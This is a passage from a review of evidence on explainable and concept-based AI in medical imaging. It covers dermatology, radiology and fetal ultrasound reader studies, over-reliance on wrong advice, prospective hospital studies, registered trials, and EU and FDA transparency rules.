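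In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues randomly assigned 153 primary care physicians to see a prediction with the model's confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V. The physicians wrote down up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, ten of which showed one of four skin conditions. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time unaided, and AI support raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), which covers the version published in *Nature Medicine*, reports that clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction.

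The same project tested 623 members of the public on telling melanomas from nevi. The written explanations produced the largest gain when the AI was right (13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone) and the largest loss when it was wrong (21.1 points, compared with 14.6). In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu concludes that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner.

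Evidence about clinicians' expertise is less consistent. In the 2024 melanoma study, the most frequent users of dermoscopy (magnified skin imaging) gained slightly more from the characteristics, and those who rarely used it did better with the verdict alone. The eye-tracking study found no such relationship, but it measured experience by years in dermatology rather than use of dermoscopy. Yan and colleagues found that junior clinicians gained most, though from the whole system rather than its explanations alone. These results don't establish that people need some knowledge of a concept before they can check it, though that seems plausible.

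In one experiment, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases with CT or MRI images, some without help and others with advice from GPT-4. A step-by-step argument for one diagnosis raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no help and by 7.2 points over a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five diagnoses added only 2.5 points over no help, and radiologists who saw it were the most likely to follow wrong advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain answer, so some of the 7.2 points may come from better diagnoses rather than from the explanations.

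### When the model is wrong

In the one melanoma study with a strict concept model, clinicians seemed to accept wrong verdicts more often when they saw the characteristics behind them. In principle, such a model should make mistakes easier to catch, because a dermatologist can dispute those characteristics. Low agreement among dermatologists may partly explain this result. A doctor who knows that colleagues often see different characteristics in the same mole has less reason to insist that the ones the model reports are absent.

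At face value, the results of Chanda and colleagues also show that the value of explanations depends on the model's accuracy. Explanations raised agreement with correct verdicts by about 1.8 percentage points and with wrong ones by 4.9, so they improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 73% of the time. The later model was right 76.9% of the time at the unfamiliar clinic, so explanations would bring almost no benefit there. The estimates of both increases are too uncertain to put much weight on the exact threshold, but persuasive explanations could do the most harm in hospitals where the model performs worse than expected.

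Yan and colleagues are more optimistic. When MUP-Net was wrong, most radiologists said that the prototypes resembled the lesion but rejected the overall prediction, and the researchers suggest that this could help doctors stick to their own correct judgements. But these were answers to a questionnaire, and the radiologists had recorded a diagnosis before they saw the network's output. Xu and colleagues found that both physicians and the public did worse with wrong AI advice when they saw it before making their own diagnosis. The melanoma studies showed the prediction together with the image, so participants did not have to make their own diagnosis first.

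Xu and colleagues describe experienced physicians as resilient to AI errors, but their task was a weak test of this. The physicians' first diagnoses were right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that bad advice could change. A study of over-reliance needs clinicians who would usually be right on their own.

It also needs enough wrong predictions. The counts below are approximate. Those for the melanoma studies are based on the assumption that the model was as accurate on the study images as in testing.

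| Study | Explanation | Clinicians | Decisions on wrong advice, per format | Finding on those decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | Characteristics and regions | 116 | 330 | 4.9 points more agreement, not significant |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | Characteristics and regions | 76 | 160 | No significant difference reported |
| Gallée and colleagues | Attribute scores and examples | 6 | 36 | Lower accuracy with both, a tendency only |
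| Kayser and colleagues | Written text | 85 | 510 | 6 to 7 points less accurate than heat maps or both |
| Xu and colleagues | Text, heat maps or similar images | 153 | 95 | Physicians described as resilient |

In the 2024 melanoma study, the 95% confidence interval for the change in agreement with wrong verdicts runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. Given this variability, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if it was about nine points or more. Detecting a five-point increase equally reliably would have taken around 370 clinicians, or more misclassified images per clinician, since each saw only about three. The eye-tracking study had no formal sample size calculation. The model probably got only six or seven of that study's 48 images wrong, so even a clear result might have reflected the peculiarities of a few moles.

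Only Kayser and colleagues, among the researchers in the table, planned for this problem. They simulated how many participants they would need and set a high rate of wrong predictions. Their study detected over-reliance, but it tested written explanations and heat maps rather than concepts. No study of concept explanations has had enough clinicians and enough wrong predictions to show whether concepts help doctors catch a model's mistakes or make doctors more likely to accept those mistakes.

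## Evidence from hospitals, and what regulators ask for

In a reader study, a clinician looks at an image and gives an answer. In a hospital, she also has a patient waiting, she may be tired or switching between tasks, and a mistake can harm someone. But she can also ignore the software, or do things that most reader studies don't allow, such as ordering another test or asking a colleague.

Hospitals also see a different mix of patients from the reader studies. Suppose a model correctly classifies 81% of melanomas and 81% of harmless moles. If half the moles are melanomas, as in the reader studies, 81% of its melanoma verdicts are right. If only 5% are melanomas, the model flags about 41 melanomas and 181 harmless moles in every 1,000, so only 18% of its melanoma verdicts are right. The explanations a dermatologist reads for the other 82% would support a false alarm.

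Ud Din and colleagues classify only four of the 51 studies they reviewed as prospective tests in clinical settings. One of the four used a concept bottleneck model.

### Feedback on fetal growth scans

Late in pregnancy, clinicians estimate a fetus's weight from ultrasound measurements of its head, abdomen and thigh bone. To measure accurately, the operator has to capture each body part in a standard plane, a cross-section that shows certain landmarks at the right angle and size. DTU Compute (2024), a department of the Technical University of Denmark, reports that scan quality varies considerably and that detection of growth abnormalities is linked to the clinician's expertise.

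Lin, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *I saw, I conceived, I concluded*, introduced a progressive concept bottleneck model that judges the quality of such images in three steps:

1. The first network outlines the anatomy by estimating, for each pixel, the probability that it belongs to a structure such as the thigh bone. The software multiplies the pixel's brightness by this probability. A pixel with a brightness of 200 keeps 180 if the probability is 0.9, but only 10 if it is 0.05, so the bone stands out against a nearly black background.
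2. The second network uses these masked images to predict properties, such as how clearly a structure is visible and whether the head looks symmetrical.
3. The last network uses the properties to decide which body part the image shows and whether it is a standard plane.

Lin and colleagues trained each step on experts' annotations instead of the previous step's predictions, to prevent leakage. An expert can correct an outline or a property, and the model recalculates everything that depends on it. The masking also makes it harder for a property to depend on the wrong part of the image, a fault that Margeloiu and colleagues found in models that classify birds. The mask still lets through some of the surroundings wherever the estimated probability is above zero.

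In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a modified version. It calculates two of the properties directly from the outlines: the structure's angle and how much of the image the structure fills. Networks predict the others, including whether an operator could correctly place the on-screen markers used for measuring. The final step has seven categories: standard and non-standard planes for each of the three body parts, and "other".

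The researchers developed the model with 9,352 images from 17 Danish hospitals, and it classified 96.3% of the test images correctly. This figure overstates how well the model handles head, abdomen and thigh images, because about 64% of all the images were background views from earlier scans, such as the spine or placenta, and the model classified all of these correctly. If the test set had the same share of background views, accuracy on the other images was about 90%. The model also classed too many images as standard planes. Only 57% of the head images and 73% of the abdomen images it put in that class belonged there, compared with 92% of the thigh images. A tool meant to improve scans should avoid this mistake, because an operator who is told that a poor image is good enough will stop trying to get a better one.

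For the prospective part, Bashir and colleagues recorded complete scans of 122 women at two hospitals and used 100 of the recordings. Experts performed 78 of these scans, and obstetricians or trainees performed the other 22. The model picked its best frame for each body part, and 36 experts compared it with the image the operator had chosen, without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's frame in 22.8% of ratings and the operator's in 24.5%, and judged the two equal in the rest. The researchers conclude that the model assesses quality as well as clinicians do. However, the operators' thigh-bone images met the criteria for a standard plane in 63% of ratings, significantly more often than the model's, which met them in 55%.

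The model's confidence scores were also higher for the experts' images than for those of the less experienced operators, averaging 0.75 and 0.44 respectively for the thigh bone. Bashir and colleagues suggest using these scores to measure competence, though a difference between group averages doesn't show that they are a fair measure of one person's competence.

Two experts then checked the model's output on 120 images. They agreed with its outlines in 83.3% of cases and with its property scores in 74.2%.

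Lastly, 46 clinicians from six hospitals looked at 12 images each and said whether the outlines and property scores were useful.

| Clinicians | Outlines useful | Property scores useful |
|---|---|---|
| 14 experts | 68.9% | 80.1% |
| 18 obstetricians | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| 14 trainees | 69.0% | 66.7% |
| All | 72.4% | 75.0% |

Trainees, who presumably have the most to learn from feedback, found the property scores least useful. Clinicians also tended to find the feedback less useful when the image was poor, which is when an operator most needs it. But Bashir and colleagues point out that the people who like a tool are not necessarily the ones who benefit from it.

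The study is prospective because the researchers recorded new scans for it. However, the model analysed the recordings, so its feedback did not guide the operators as they scanned. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure its effect on scan quality or patients' outcomes. Clinicians could not correct the concepts, although Lin and colleagues had designed the model to allow this. The results show that a concept model can process ordinary hospital scans and that most clinicians expect its feedback to help.

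### Why advice about an image is easier to act on

If the screen shows that one end of the thigh bone is barely visible, the operator can tilt the probe and see within seconds whether the bone looks clearer and the score rises. If the advice was wrong, she has lost a little time. A dermatologist who reads "melanoma: grey patterns" can't change the mole to test the finding. She has to decide whether to believe it, and she may not learn whether it was right until a laboratory has examined the tissue. If she decides against a biopsy, she may never learn.

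Judging image quality also suits a concept model because professional guidelines define a standard plane by a list of visible criteria. Predicting those criteria correctly is nearly enough to judge the image, much as the radiologists' findings nearly determine a knee's grade, but no such list fully determines whether a mole is malignant.

Some problems are beyond the operator's control. DTU Compute lists layers of fat and the position of organs among the things that make it hard to get clear images. Telling an operator that a landmark is hard to see doesn't help if no movement of the probe will reveal it, and under time pressure it could prolong the scan needlessly. This might be one reason clinicians found the feedback on poor images less useful.

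### Chest X-rays in an emergency department

In their review, Ud Din and colleagues give a lot of weight to a study in which 45 emergency physicians saw AI predictions with heat maps while treating patients. They report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses. The original study, *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020), doesn't support that description.

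Carlile and colleagues introduced the software at two hospitals in Southern California during the first wave of the pandemic. It took about four minutes to produce a coloured overlay for each chest X-ray. Over one month, the researchers collected 202 responses to a three-question survey, kept short to avoid interrupting patient care. They did not record physicians' diagnoses before and after they saw the overlay, and they had no comparison group, so the study could not establish whether diagnoses changed.

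In 41 of the 202 responses (20%), the physician said that the overlay had contributed to a decision. The survey allowed several answers about what it had affected:

| Decision | Responses |
|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 12 |
| Tests | 11 |
| Time spent in the department | 11 |
| Final diagnosis | 6 |
| Admission or discharge | 4 |
| Other | 9 |

Several physicians said they had ordered a COVID-19 test because of the software and that the result was positive. Physicians could decline the survey, and those who answered may have misjudged the software's influence. Even so, the table suggests that reader studies could miss much of what such a tool does, because most record only the diagnosis.

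The overlay showed the network's estimate, for each pixel, of the probability of consolidation, the cloudy appearance of lung tissue filled with fluid. The review also wrongly describes this overlay as a Grad-CAM explanation. Because the colours were the prediction itself, the study can't show the effect of adding an explanation to a prediction. It tested a heat map rather than a list of concepts, so it provides little evidence about whether concept models would affect decisions in an emergency department.

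### Trials and authorised devices

Ud Din and colleagues, whose search ran to November 2025, found no randomised clinical trials of explainable AI in medical imaging. They also found no studies of patient outcomes, or of whether clinicians, over time, learn when to trust a model, stop reading its explanations or lose their own skills.

One registered trial comes close to the comparison needed for concept models. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Support in Novice's Decision-making for Ultrasound Fetal Weight Estimation (scan-AId)*, a Copenhagen training academy planned to randomise 75 medical students with no experience of fetal or abdominal ultrasound into three groups. One group would see only a verdict, such as "standard plane" or "off plane". The second would also see outlines and a description of the anatomy, and the third would have a poster of the standard planes. One student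 from each group would scan the same pregnant woman within five days of an expert measuring her fetus.

The difference between the two AI groups would show what the explanations add. But with 25 students in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, about 0.8 standard deviations. Having students scan the same women may let the trial detect smaller differences. The trial excludes women with a body mass index of 30 or more, so it avoids some of the hardest scans. No results seem to have been published.

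Another registered trial, *Human AI collaborative intelligence for improving fetal flow management*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, involves 92 clinicians and ultrasound images of fetal blood flow. It compares explainable feedback with no feedback, so any benefit could come from the AI's verdict rather than its explanation.

Researchers have tested other kinds of ultrasound assistance in randomised trials. In *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)*, software found the standard planes and took measurements for one sonographer in each pair, while the other worked manually. *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices* randomised 30 nurses and emergency technicians to scan with or without a live display of image quality. A trial in *BMC Medical Education* (2025) found that live instructions for moving the probe helped beginners capture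 two views of the heart. These trials show that researchers can randomise operators and measure the scans they produce, but none compares showing a model's verdict with and without the concepts behind it.

It is unclear whether any authorised medical device uses a concept bottleneck. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, but the list doesn't record how those devices explain their output. The software in Carlile and colleagues' study carried the label "for investigational use only".

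### What the law requires

The main European and American regulatory texts require less than Ud Din and colleagues suggest when they write that regulatory frameworks increasingly mandate explainability as a safety mechanism.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. This covers most software that helps diagnose disease from images. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. They must also describe its ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the act allows for systems that offer no explanation.

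Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the act's term for over-reliance. A concept model could help them interpret the output, but the reader studies don't show that seeing concepts reduces over-reliance, so a developer can't assume that adding concepts meets the requirement on automation bias.

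Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, including the role AI played in them. This right covers a set list of uses, which includes emergency triage but not ordinary diagnosis from images.

In December 2026, these duties did not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The act as adopted applies them from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest.

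The FDA's main statement on the subject is *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), a set of guiding principles issued with the Canadian and British regulators. It defines transparency as clearly communicating appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends describing the model, its performance and its limitations to users, and includes a short sample summary. Neither document is legally binding.

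Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if those professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. But the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a concept model that analyses X-rays or photographs of moles would not qualify, however clear its explanations.

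Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance requires a model to be interpretable by design. A black box with good documentation, known error rates and workable oversight could satisfy both. Rudin has proposed a much stricter rule, which would ban black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.
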